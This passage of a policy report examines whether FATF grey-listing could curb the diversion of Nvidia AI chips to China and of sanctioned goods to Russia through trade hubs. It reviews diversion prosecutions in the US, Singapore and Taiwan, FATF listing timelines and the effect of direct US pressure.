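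But American pressure explains the same events at least as well. The UAE's banks acted after the sanctions on Ak Bars Bank, and the central bank acted against MTS Bank about five weeks after the United States sanctioned MTS. The threat to foreign banks also remained after both hubs left the grey list, which would explain why the controls lasted. India had no action plan, yet its banks reacted about as fast as Turkish ones. OSW, a Polish research institute, concludes in *A game of cat and mouse* that governments that had not imposed sanctions typically acted only under pressure from those that had.

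The records show at most that action plans may have made banks better at carrying out an instruction that came from outside the FATF. Even that is uncertain, because large banks in Dubai and Istanbul already screened customers against American sanctions lists before the FATF grey-listed their countries.

Completing an FATF action plan was not enough to satisfy the governments behind the export controls. In May 2025, EU officials reported some success in stopping re-exports through Armenia, India, Serbia and Uzbekistan, but continuing problems with Türkiye, the UAE and Kazakhstan, according to Kun.uz's *EU reports success in blocking military-use exports to Russia via Uzbekistan* (2025). The FATF had removed Türkiye and the UAE from its grey list in 2024. None of the four countries where the EU reported success had been on the list since Russia invaded Ukraine.

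### False destinations and new routes

Official export statistics record the destination that the exporter declares. Russian records show $465 million of high-priority goods arriving from Türkiye in the first ten months of 2023, or about $46 million a month. Turkish statistics for almost the same period show average exports of less than $18 million a month to Russia and five other former Soviet countries combined. Goods in transit and higher prices on arrival explain some of the gap. False paperwork probably explains some of it too, because Türkiye recorded exports to neighbouring countries that were missing from those countries' import figures.

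The fall in Türkiye's exports in 2024 may therefore be partly a change in what traders wrote on their forms. Russian records could have settled this, but they are incomplete after 2023. At least some of the fall was probably real, given the reports of blocked payments.

The same problem affects the figures for chips. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, compared two sets of records for the top tier of integrated circuits. Exporting countries reported that sales to Russia in 2022 and 2023 were between a third and a half of the pre-war level. But Russian customs recorded imports rising from between $50 million and $150 million a month before the war to nearly $300 million in December 2022 and again in December 2023.

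Part of that increase came from higher prices, because the controls made the chips that still reached Russia more expensive. Bilousova and colleagues found that Russia was paying 2.2 times as much as before for chips from Analog Devices and 2.6 times as much for those from Texas Instruments, both American manufacturers.

A fall in trade through one hub is also weak evidence of a fall in Russia's total imports, because traders can switch routes. According to Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025), Russia's imports of banned products from the Western countries that banned them fell by 55 per cent after the invasion, but its total imports of those products fell by only 27 per cent through 2023. The Moscow Times reported that some of the goods Türkiye stopped sending to Russia now seem to go first to Kazakhstan or Azerbaijan, which Türkiye's export block does not cover. India's trade grew by several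 times as much as Türkiye's shrank in the same months.

Malaysia and Thailand, two countries that BIS now considers likely routes for AI chips, also appear in these records. Malaysia's shipments of bearings, optical parts and similar goods to Russia peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million in most months of 2025. Thailand's high-priority exports to Russia reached $32 million in February 2025, the highest monthly total on record. Risinger and colleagues had no figures for Thailand after that month.

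## AI chip diversion cases and the hubs involved

Nobody has publicly credited a bank or a financial-intelligence unit with exposing any of the main AI chip diversion cases. Malaysia and Singapore, the hubs that appear most often in these cases, are far from the FATF's listing thresholds. Malaysia's permit rule and Singapore's latest offer to help with enforcement both came within days of American threats or penalties.

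### How many chips reach China

Any total is a rough estimate, because successful diverters leave few public records. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They had to rely on press reports and other public evidence, so the range matters more than the median. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

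If a server with eight accelerators costs $350,000, $1 billion buys about 23,000 chips. At that pace, about 90,000 a year would reach China, which is within Grunewald and Fist's range.

Court cases give a much lower figure because they cover only the people who were caught. Four US cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026 involve about $974 million of chips and servers, according to Faisal's *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). That is about 22,000 chips at the same price. The total seems to include only $510 million from the largest case, in which the supplier sold $2.5 billion of servers. If all $2.5 billion of those servers went to China, the four cases would cover about 68,000 chips. However, investigators intercepted some of the goods before they left.

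The median estimate of 140,000 chips would mean payments of about $6 billion in 2024. Much of that money presumably passed through banks.

### Singapore's fraud case

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip-off about servers that might contain Nvidia chips. Police charged three men in February 2025 and a fourth executive in April 2026. By July they had also charged four companies, three of them from the Aperia group.

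Prosecutors say three Aperia executives told the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of their servers, according to Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). The servers went on to Malaysia instead. Another defendant allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. In March 2025 prosecutors told the court that the case involved about $390 million.

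Police have frozen a house worth about $43 million and seized less than $1 million in bank funds. Two executives also face charges over money in their personal accounts, part of which allegedly came from the fraud.

On 13 November 2026 police charged a fifth person and two more companies. The companies allegedly obtained 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports. The police treat the servers as proceeds of Aperia's fraud, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). A company that buys diverted servers can therefore face a laundering charge in Singapore without ever handling the original buyer's money. Each of the 41 charges carries up to ten years in prison.

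A hub without controls on chips can still prosecute diverters for fraud and laundering. The alleged crime is lying to the supplier, so prosecutors may not have to prove where the servers ended up. But this approach works only if somebody lied, and it is slow. Singapore was still adding defendants 21 months after the first charges.

### Megaspeed and the missing American evidence

In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs also began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company and large buyer of Nvidia chips. According to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared.

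To find out, they needed records from abroad, especially from Super Micro. The ministry says the company cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore asked American officials for help in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but received little. In February 2026 the police decided they had too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over the declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information and barred her from returning to the country. The investigation into Megaspeed and six other people continues, though none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

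This is only Singapore's account, but it would badly weaken an American attempt to nominate Singapore for poor cooperation, because Singapore could present its own list of unanswered requests.

The United States added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, alleging that the company had diverted advanced chips to China. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that the country's investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

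### The Super Micro case

The largest US prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company that uses Nvidia chips in many of its machines. Prosecutors have charged Wally Liaw, its co-founder; Steven Chang, the former head of its Taiwan business; and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker. They have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

The alleged scheme has brought Super Micro about $2.5 billion in sales since 2024, according to Parameter, a financial news site. One buyer in Southeast Asia accounted for $510 million of those sales in about three weeks in spring 2025, and the servers went on to China. Some travelled in unmarked boxes.

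The buyer then had to persuade inspectors that it still had the machines. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, inspectors had seen non-working dummies and the real servers had already gone to China. That December, the night before a US Commerce Department inspection, a recording captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions at the inspection.

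Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026 and must testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Two of the bank accounts in the case, both at Taiwan's Taishin Bank, are frozen.

These inspections show that an official who counts boxes and reads labels can miss the removal of more than 2,000 servers, so a hub that copied the usual checks might achieve little. To detect such a removal, an inspector would need to switch the machines on, or the chips would need to report their own location.

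### Other cases in the United States and Taiwan

The other American cases are similar. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company over more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In Houston, warehouse workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The Justice Department valued the goods at $160 million or more.

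In the Tampa case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal. The defendants allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand before investigators stopped two further shipments. The case shows that a diverter can set up the front company in the United States, which received the FATF's lowest rating for transparency of company ownership.

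Payment usually came by bank transfer from China or Hong Kong. The Justice Department traced more than $50 million in transfers from China in the Houston case and about $3.9 million in Tampa. In an August 2025 Los Angeles case against two people behind a company called ALX Solutions, the goods went to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the money came from other companies in Hong Kong and China. Banks treat a payment from someone other than the stated customer as a warning sign, so a careful bank might have questioned these transfers.

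In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They say 74 of the servers reached China. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), prosecutors called an Nvidia manager the "central figure", and this is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. The Next Web (2026) mentions a related investigation into a route through Japan.

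### Who exposed the schemes

The table covers eight official cases and one journalistic investigation. It lists what first raised suspicion only where officials, companies or reporters have made that public.

| Case | Alleged size | Places on the route | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | $510 million, within $2.5 billion of sales | Southeast Asia | Not public |
| Californian company owner | More than $300 million | Not public | Not public |
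| Houston relabelling | At least $160 million | A US warehouse | Not public |
| Tampa property company | About $3.9 million | Malaysia, Thailand | Not public |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | Not public |
| Aperia, Singapore | About $390 million | Singapore, Malaysia | Anonymous informant |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Not established | Singapore, Malaysia | Apparently the same tip-off |
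| B300 servers, Taiwan | 130 servers | Taiwan | Authorities, with help from the supplier |
| Chinese-owned US firms | Not established | United States, Southeast Asia | Journalists |

Two cases came to light through informants, one through a supplier's help and one through journalists. No case is traced to banks or customs officers, and the source of the other five is unknown. The Taiwanese entry rests partly on the company's own statement that it worked closely with the authorities (Supermicro, 2026). It issued the statement after the authorities had seized 50 servers and arrested three people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro says it assisted Taiwanese authorities in server smuggling bust*. The last entry is a CBS News investigation, described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). It found that some US companies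 with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. These deals may have been legal.

The count of zero for banks may understate their role, because banks are usually forbidden to reveal that they have reported a customer, and prosecutors seldom say which report started a case. Some of the five unexplained cases could have begun with a bank's report. But if banks were catching many diverters, officials trying to encourage such reports would have good reason to say so.

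Singapore's banks report suspected breaches of other countries' sanctions. Between 2020 and 2024, the country's financial-intelligence unit received 1,905 reports related to proliferation financing, including suspected breaches of any other country's sanctions, according to the FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026). Only 165 of them definitely concerned the UN's sanctions on North Korea. In 2023 and 2024, the unit also passed on 34 sets of intelligence on wider concerns, such as US sanctions. A bank that suspected a server reseller could therefore report it to the unit.

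Suppliers may know more than banks do. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a group of 15 security and AI specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that those customers were diverting chips. This has not been established, but a manufacturer can ask why a customer never requests repairs or software updates for its servers, whereas a bank sees only an invoice.

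### How near the hubs are to the grey list

| Hub | Latest full evaluation | Distance from a listing threshold | Exposure to foreign banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Adopted October 2025 | Far | Medium |
| Singapore | Published May 2026 | Far | Very high |
| UAE | Published 2020; next debate due February 2027 | Over it in 2020, probably below it now | High |
| Hong Kong | Published 2019 | Far, on old evidence | Very high |
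| Thailand | Published 2017 | Too old to tell | Medium |
| Vietnam | Published 2022 | Listed since June 2023 | Medium |
| Taiwan | Published 2019 | Far, on old evidence | Medium |

The last column is a judgement based on how much each economy depends on international finance and dollar payments. High exposure does not necessarily mean large losses, since foreign banks already know Singapore and Hong Kong well.

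**Malaysia** appears in more of these cases than any other hub, usually as a transit point for servers from the United States or Singapore. FATF assessors nevertheless rated it substantially effective on proliferation financing, a better result than Singapore's. That rating covers only UN sanctions, so we can infer almost nothing from it about chip diversion.

Malaysia has five moderate ratings and no low ones. To meet a threshold for review on effectiveness, it would need either six low ratings or at least nine moderate or low ratings, four more than it has now, with at least two of them low. It is even further from the other thresholds because it has no poor ratings for its laws.

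The FATF rates Malaysia's international cooperation as moderate, which gives American officials an opening. In *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing*, the FATF tells the country to strengthen this cooperation within three years and to show a sustained rise in laundering prosecutions and convictions. Both changes could help in a chip case. But the FATF has also just moved Malaysia to "regular follow-up", its lightest category of monitoring, according to Bernama, the national news agency. The government therefore has little reason to fear the grey list before the three years are over.

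**Singapore** has no low effectiveness ratings and four moderate ones, for company ownership, money-laundering prosecutions, terrorist-financing controls and proliferation financing. Only two of its 40 ratings for technical compliance, which measure its laws against FATF standards, are poor. Both concern the ownership of companies and trusts, and neither is on a core Recommendation.

The assessors found weaknesses that a chip diverter could use. Officials mostly do not verify ownership records beyond the checks that banks and other firms make on their customers. Police opened more than 11,000 money-laundering investigations in five years, but almost all followed complaints from victims of online fraud. Chip diversion leaves no such victim to complain, because the server maker has been paid.

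Singapore's prosecutions over trade with North Korea show how much a local law matters. Singapore bans all trade with North Korea, and its courts have convicted 22 people and eight companies in related cases since 2020. One man was sentenced to five weeks in prison for exporting strawberry milk. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so sending an AI server to China is not by itself the same kind of offence.

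**The UAE** does not appear in the prosecutions in the table, though US officials have long worried about chips passing through it. Until the FATF completes its new evaluation, ratings from 2020 are a poor guide to how close the country is to a second grey-listing.

American export rules treat **Hong Kong** as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes. A seller who declares Hong Kong as the destination already needs a licence, so a diverter gains more by naming Malaysia. Hong Kong companies are still useful for making payments, as the Los Angeles case shows. Hong Kong's 2019 FATF evaluation put it in regular follow-up, and China would presumably oppose any attempt to grey-list it.

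**Thailand** was on the alleged route in the Tampa case. Its last full evaluation is nine years old, so the next one could lead to grey-listing without any mention of chips.

Some newer cases involve places outside these hubs. Many of the servers are made in Taiwan, so diverters there can start close to the factory. Indonesia is better known for rented computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, which was legal at the time. The FATF evaluated Indonesia and Brazil in 2023. Neither country appears in the cases above, although the November rule covers both.

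### Vietnam after three years on the list

Vietnam is the only hub in the table already grey-listed, so it should offer the most direct evidence of how a listing affects chip controls. It has been on the list since June 2023, and the October 2026 plenary criticised its slow progress.

The FATF's plan for Vietnam covers supervision, company ownership, money-laundering investigations and UN sanctions on proliferation, but not chip controls. Vietnam nevertheless issued its first general decree on strategic trade in October 2025, which set up a system for controlling exports of sensitive goods. At the time, it was negotiating with the United States over tariffs, and it had long wanted Washington to remove it from the groups of countries that face tighter American export rules.

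Vietnam issued a decree on export controls, which its FATF plan doesn't mention, while falling behind on the plan itself. Its wish for access to American technology and markets explains this better than the grey list does. The decree's effect on chip diversion is harder to judge, because diverters already had little reason to choose Vietnam. The United States required licences for advanced chips going there, but not for those going to Malaysia or Singapore.

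### What has made hubs act

Malaysia's main step was to require a permit, from 14 July 2025, for the export, transshipment or transit of advanced AI chips of American origin. Traders had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. In March, Malaysia's trade minister had said that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. On 4 July, Bloomberg reported that the United States was drafting a rule to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

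The timing of the permit rule fits the American threat much better than it fits the FATF's assessment of Malaysia. The FATF's assessors had visited that February and the government was awaiting their verdict, but they were not assessing export controls. Malaysia also had a reason to please Washington over tariffs, since President Trump had announced a 25 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods a week before the permit rule.

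The permit rule gives Malaysian police and banks a local crime to look for, but it does less about chips that a Chinese company uses inside a Malaysian data centre. The United States still imposed its own licence requirement on Malaysia in November 2026, either because it thought Malaysia was enforcing the rule poorly or because it did not want to depend on another government's permits.

Singapore moved closer to the American position in the same month. BIS announced the new licence requirement on 16 November and blacklisted Megaspeed a week later. On 24 November Wong said that Singapore was working with the United States on a mechanism to make American chip controls easier to enforce, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement* (2026). The two governments had already discussed Megaspeed in Washington on 12 and 13 November, so the blacklisting may have hastened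 an agreement that was coming anyway.

A threat to withhold chips frightens these governments because they want their own data centres. The new rule could raise costs in Thailand and give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators there, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). BIS can also extend the requirement to more countries without waiting for an international body. Grey-listing would instead spread the cost over banks, borrowers and exporters, most of whom have nothing to do with chips.

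The best argument that the FATF could still matter is reputation. Singapore's ministry justified its prosecutions by citing the country's standing as a "trusted international trading and business hub", which a grey-listing would damage. But Singapore's good FATF ratings also support that reputation, and it has them without enforcing American export controls.

### Selling chips to the hubs

The United States makes its threats less consistent by approving chip sales, most clearly to the UAE. In May 2025 the two governments announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. In July 2026 the department began letting approved Emirati buyers import advanced chips without individual licences.

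These sales could reduce diversion if the conditions work, since a company that depends on future American shipments would risk losing them by diverting chips. They also give the United States a way to punish the UAE without a FATF vote. But American suppliers and the companies that plan to use the campus now have an interest in the shipments continuing, and a campaign to grey-list the UAE would put their business at risk.

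The same tension exists in Southeast Asia, on a smaller scale. BIS exempts companies with American headquarters from the new licence requirement, so they can keep expanding their data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If a grey-listing made foreign banks wary of those countries, these projects could also cost more.

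## How long grey-listing takes, compared with chip generations and other pressure

Grey-listing usually takes years. In eight cases that began with an evaluation, the median time from the assessors' visit to the listing was 31 months. The countries that have since left the list left about five years after the visit. A nomination could put a hub on the list in about five months if the plenary agreed. American threats have taken two to seven months to change what hubs do.

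### Nine countries' dates

The report dates below come from FATF's *Calendrier d'évaluations* and are usually the month of publication, which can be a few months after a plenary adopted the report.

| Country | Visit ended | Report | Listed | Removed | Months from visit to listing | Months on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Sep 2021 | Jul 2022 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2026 | 25 | 36 |
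| Monaco | Mar 2022 | Jan 2023 | Jun 2024 | Oct 2026 | 27 | 28 |
| Malta | Nov 2018 | Sep 2019 | Jun 2021 | Jun 2022 | 31 | 12 |
| Philippines | Nov 2018 | Oct 2019 | Jun 2021 | Feb 2025 | 31 | 44 |
| Türkiye | Mar 2019 | Oct 2019 | Oct 2021 | Jun 2024 | 31 | 32 |
| UAE | Jul 2019 | Apr 2020 | Mar 2022 | Feb 2024 | 32 | 23 |
| South Africa | Nov 2019 | Oct 2021 | Feb 2023 | Oct 2025 | 39 | 32 |
| Vietnam | Nov 2019 | Jan 2022 | Jun 2023 | Still listed | 43 | 42 so far |
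| Pakistan | Nominated Feb 2018 | None used | Jun 2018 | Oct 2022 | 4, from nomination | 52 |

The median stay on the list was 32 months, with a range of 12 to 52. For the seven countries that had both an evaluation and a removal, the median time from the evaluation visit to removal was 61 months, with a range of 43 to 75.

This non-random sample favours financial centres and larger economies, which resemble the chip hubs more than most listed countries do, and includes Pakistan as the main example of a nomination. All but Vietnam have left the list, so the sample probably understates how long countries generally stay on it. Syria and Yemen, for example, have been listed since 2010.

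The wait between a country's report and its listing has become shorter and more regular. The pandemic delayed several of the older cases. According to The Paypers' *FATF concludes plenary marks milestones on evaluations and monitoring*, the FATF added Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and Lebanon in October 2024. That was 16 or 17 months after the dates of their reports. It added Bosnia and Herzegovina in June 2026, 15 months after its report. Iraq, which the US Treasury says was added at the same meeting, had waited 37 months.

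Leaving the list still takes a long time. Of the four countries added in October 2024, Algeria left after 20 months and Côte d'Ivoire after 24, while the other two remain on it. Malta's 12-month stay is exceptional. Its action plan was short and mostly concerned company ownership and tax crime.

### The shortest time the rules allow

The October 2024 edition of the FATF's Procedures requires at least 29 weeks between the end of the assessors' visit and the plenary debate. The Council of Europe's *Rules of procedure for the 6th round of mutual evaluations* set the same minimum for its regional body, MONEYVAL. The assessors spend about five weeks on a first draft, the country has four weeks to comment, and a second draft goes through another round. The FATF can shorten this period only in exceptional cases and with the country's consent, which a government that fears a bad report has no reason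 to give.

The 12-month observation period follows. The country then reports to the Joint Group, which presents its findings at the review group's next meeting, four months later. A country can therefore be listed at the earliest 16 months after the plenary adopts the report, or about 23 months after the visit. Bulgaria was listed 25 months after its visit and Monaco 27 months after, both close to this minimum, so the FATF could not speed up the process much without changing its rules.

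A nomination skips most of these steps. After a month's notice, the plenary decides whether to accept the case. If it does, the Joint Group prepares a report and an action plan for the next plenary, which can list the country. Pakistan's listing followed this timetable, with four months between the two plenaries.

The table applies both sets of rules to an imaginary hub that is an FATF member. It assumes that every vote goes against the hub and that nobody misses a deadline.

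| Step | Nomination | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Process begins | January 2027, with a letter | March 2027, when the visit ends |
| Plenary accepts the case or adopts the report | February 2027 | October 2027 |
| Observation period ends | None | October 2028 |
| Earliest listing | June 2027 | February 2029 |
| First scheduled progress report | February 2028 | October 2029 |
| Earliest removal on the normal schedule | June 2028 | February 2030 |
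| Removal after the median stay of 32 months | February 2030 | October 2031 |

A listed country normally reports at every second plenary. Once it has completed its plan, a team visits, usually for two days, and the next plenary decides whether to remove it from the list. Monaco completed this last stage in four months, the minimum.

The first reforms could come well before removal, but they would mostly be new laws. Pakistan issued an ordinance within weeks of the American proposal to list it, but its first major conviction, of Hafiz Saeed, came 20 months after the listing. At that pace, a hub listed in June 2027 would get a comparable conviction in February 2029.

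Monaco's financial-security authority grew from around 20 staff to nearly 80 over four years, and in 2026 it fined the bank UBS €6 million, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). The fine came about four years after the assessors' visit. At that pace, a hub visited in March 2027 would reach the same stage in early 2031.

Foreign banks' legal duties can also begin long after the FATF grey-lists a country. The EU's listing of Monaco took effect in August 2025, more than 13 months after the FATF's.

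### When each hub could be listed

The UAE is the only major chip hub whose evaluation reaches the FATF plenary in 2027. If it fails in February 2027, the FATF could grey-list it again in June 2028 at the earliest. The FATF's calendar has Thailand's regional body debating the country's evaluation in July 2029. The FATF plenary would normally start the observation period that October, so an evaluation could not put Thailand on the grey list before February 2031.

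Hong Kong and Indonesia follow in June 2030, so their earliest date is October 2031. Brazil's is February 2032. These calculations assume that evaluations happen on schedule, but they have often been delayed.

Malaysia next reports to the FATF in February 2029 and Singapore in June 2029, each ten plenaries after its recent evaluation. If either has not completed its key actions by then, the FATF would first send a high-level mission and could then issue a public statement.

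### How much would change in the meantime

Nvidia announced its A100 chip in May 2020, the first Hopper chip 22 months later in March 2022, and Blackwell 24 months after that in March 2024. Improved versions such as the H200 appeared in between. Nvidia planned to ship the next generation, Rubin, in the second half of 2026. Even the fastest listing after an evaluation therefore takes about one chip generation.

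Nvidia announced its Hopper generation of chips in the month that the assessors left Monaco. It had announced Blackwell by the time the FATF grey-listed the country, and the FATF removed Monaco from the list at about the time Rubin was due.

A slow reform could still be useful. A customs officer who has learned to inspect AI servers can do so whichever chips they contain, and older chips still find buyers. The defendants in the Tampa case allegedly shipped A100s, a model that was then at least four years old.

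The more serious effect of delay is the number of chips smuggled while the FATF is working. If smugglers took 140,000 chips a year into China, the median estimate for 2024, about 270,000 would arrive during the 23 months between a visit and the earliest listing. About 58,000 would arrive during the five months of a nomination. A single hub handles only part of this flow, but a listing might not immediately stop any of it.

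Computing power also grows faster than the number of chips, since each new generation is more powerful. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips in use was doubling about every ten months. At that rate it would grow almost fivefold in 23 months. If diverted computing power grew at the same rate, about four-fifths of what was in use on the day of the listing would have arrived since the visit.

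The same growth means that most of the computing power a late reform could block has not yet been built. A delay until 2031 would matter less for the total in 2035 than for what Chinese developers can train in 2028.

Diversion routes can change faster than chip generations or the FATF's process. India's shipments of high-priority goods to Russia doubled between June and August 2024, then fell by 95 per cent in a month. In the Super Micro case, the buyer took $510 million of servers in about three weeks, which is less time than the notice a delegation must give before nominating a country.

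AI servers may be harder to reroute than small electronic parts, because the buyer needs a believable data centre and a supplier willing to ship to it. But diverters need only a few countries where they can meet these conditions, and the FATF would have to begin a separate case against each.

### How quickly other threats have worked

The table shows how long countries took to visibly change their conduct after a threat, using cases from earlier sections. In the FATF cases, the threat begins with the visit to the UAE and the nomination of Pakistan.

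| Source of pressure | Threat begins | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on foreign banks | December 2023 | Turkish payments slow or stop | 2 months |
| US order on foreign banks | December 2023 | Türkiye's high-priority exports to Russia are 83 per cent lower | 7 months |
| US official's visit to Türkiye | August 2024 | Customs system blocks American-origin goods | 2 months at most |
| US letter to Indian banks | July 2024 | India's shipments collapse | 2 months |
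| US demand that Malaysia monitor chips | March 2025 | Permit rule takes effect | 4 months |
| EU envoy's visits to Kazakhstan | April 2023 | Envoy praises a decline in re-exports | 14 months |
| FATF nomination of Pakistan | February 2018 | Ordinance against listed groups, which later lapses | Weeks |
| FATF nomination of Pakistan | February 2018 | Conviction of Saeed | 24 months |
| FATF evaluation of the UAE | July 2019 | Specialised money-laundering court | About 2 years |

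The direct threats usually worked much faster than grey-listing. But the comparison favors them because it leaves out most of the threats that failed, such as the order on foreign banks in China's case. Some of the changes were also easy to make. A customs agency can block a product code in weeks, whereas a complex prosecution, such as Singapore's server-fraud case, can take years no matter who demands it. If the FATF asked a hub only for a new rule, it might get one about as quickly as Washington does.

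The FATF requires countries to enforce rules as well as adopt them, which makes its process slower, but the results may last longer than a concession made to avoid a tariff.

### Reform before a listing

Governments often begin to reform before the FATF lists them, so the threat of listing may work years sooner than the listing dates suggest. The table of past listings also leaves out cases where the threat worked, because a country that reforms enough during its observation period is not listed.

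Latvia is the best example of a country that made changes under review and avoided grey-listing. Assessors visited in November 2017, according to the Council of Europe, and the country's poor results in their July 2018 report put it under review. Latvia rewrote its laws, and its banks gave up much of their business with foreign depositors. In February 2020 the FATF decided not to list it.

Latvia was also under direct American pressure. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed cutting ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, off from the American financial system, partly over transactions linked to North Korea's weapons programme. The bank collapsed less than two weeks later. The FATF's threat probably shaped the reforms that followed, but nobody can say how far Latvia would have reformed without the collapse.

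The FATF's deadlines give governments a reason to start early. A country and the secretariat agree on a timetable at least 18 months before the plenary debate. The country submits information about its laws seven months before the assessors visit, and the assessors count only laws and results in place by the time they leave. A government that waits for the report before acting has therefore missed its best chance to improve its ratings.

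Early reform doesn't always prevent a listing. According to BusinessNow.mt's *FATF sets new standards for more timely effective assessments*, Malta had no poor ratings left for its laws by 2021, but the FATF listed it anyway. The UAE was also listed despite its early reforms.

How much early reform helps against chip diversion depends on what a government expects the FATF to assess. Thailand's assessors are due in November 2028, so its officials will probably be tightening company registers and pressing banks to check their customers by early 2028. This could expose a diverter's front company about three years before Thailand could be grey-listed. But the assessment would give Thailand no reason to start inspecting servers, since inspections would not improve its ratings.

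Malaysia and Singapore have little to prepare for before 2029. The United States could threaten to nominate them at any time, and they might act within weeks if they believed the plenary would agree. Otherwise, the speed of the nomination procedure would make no difference to them.
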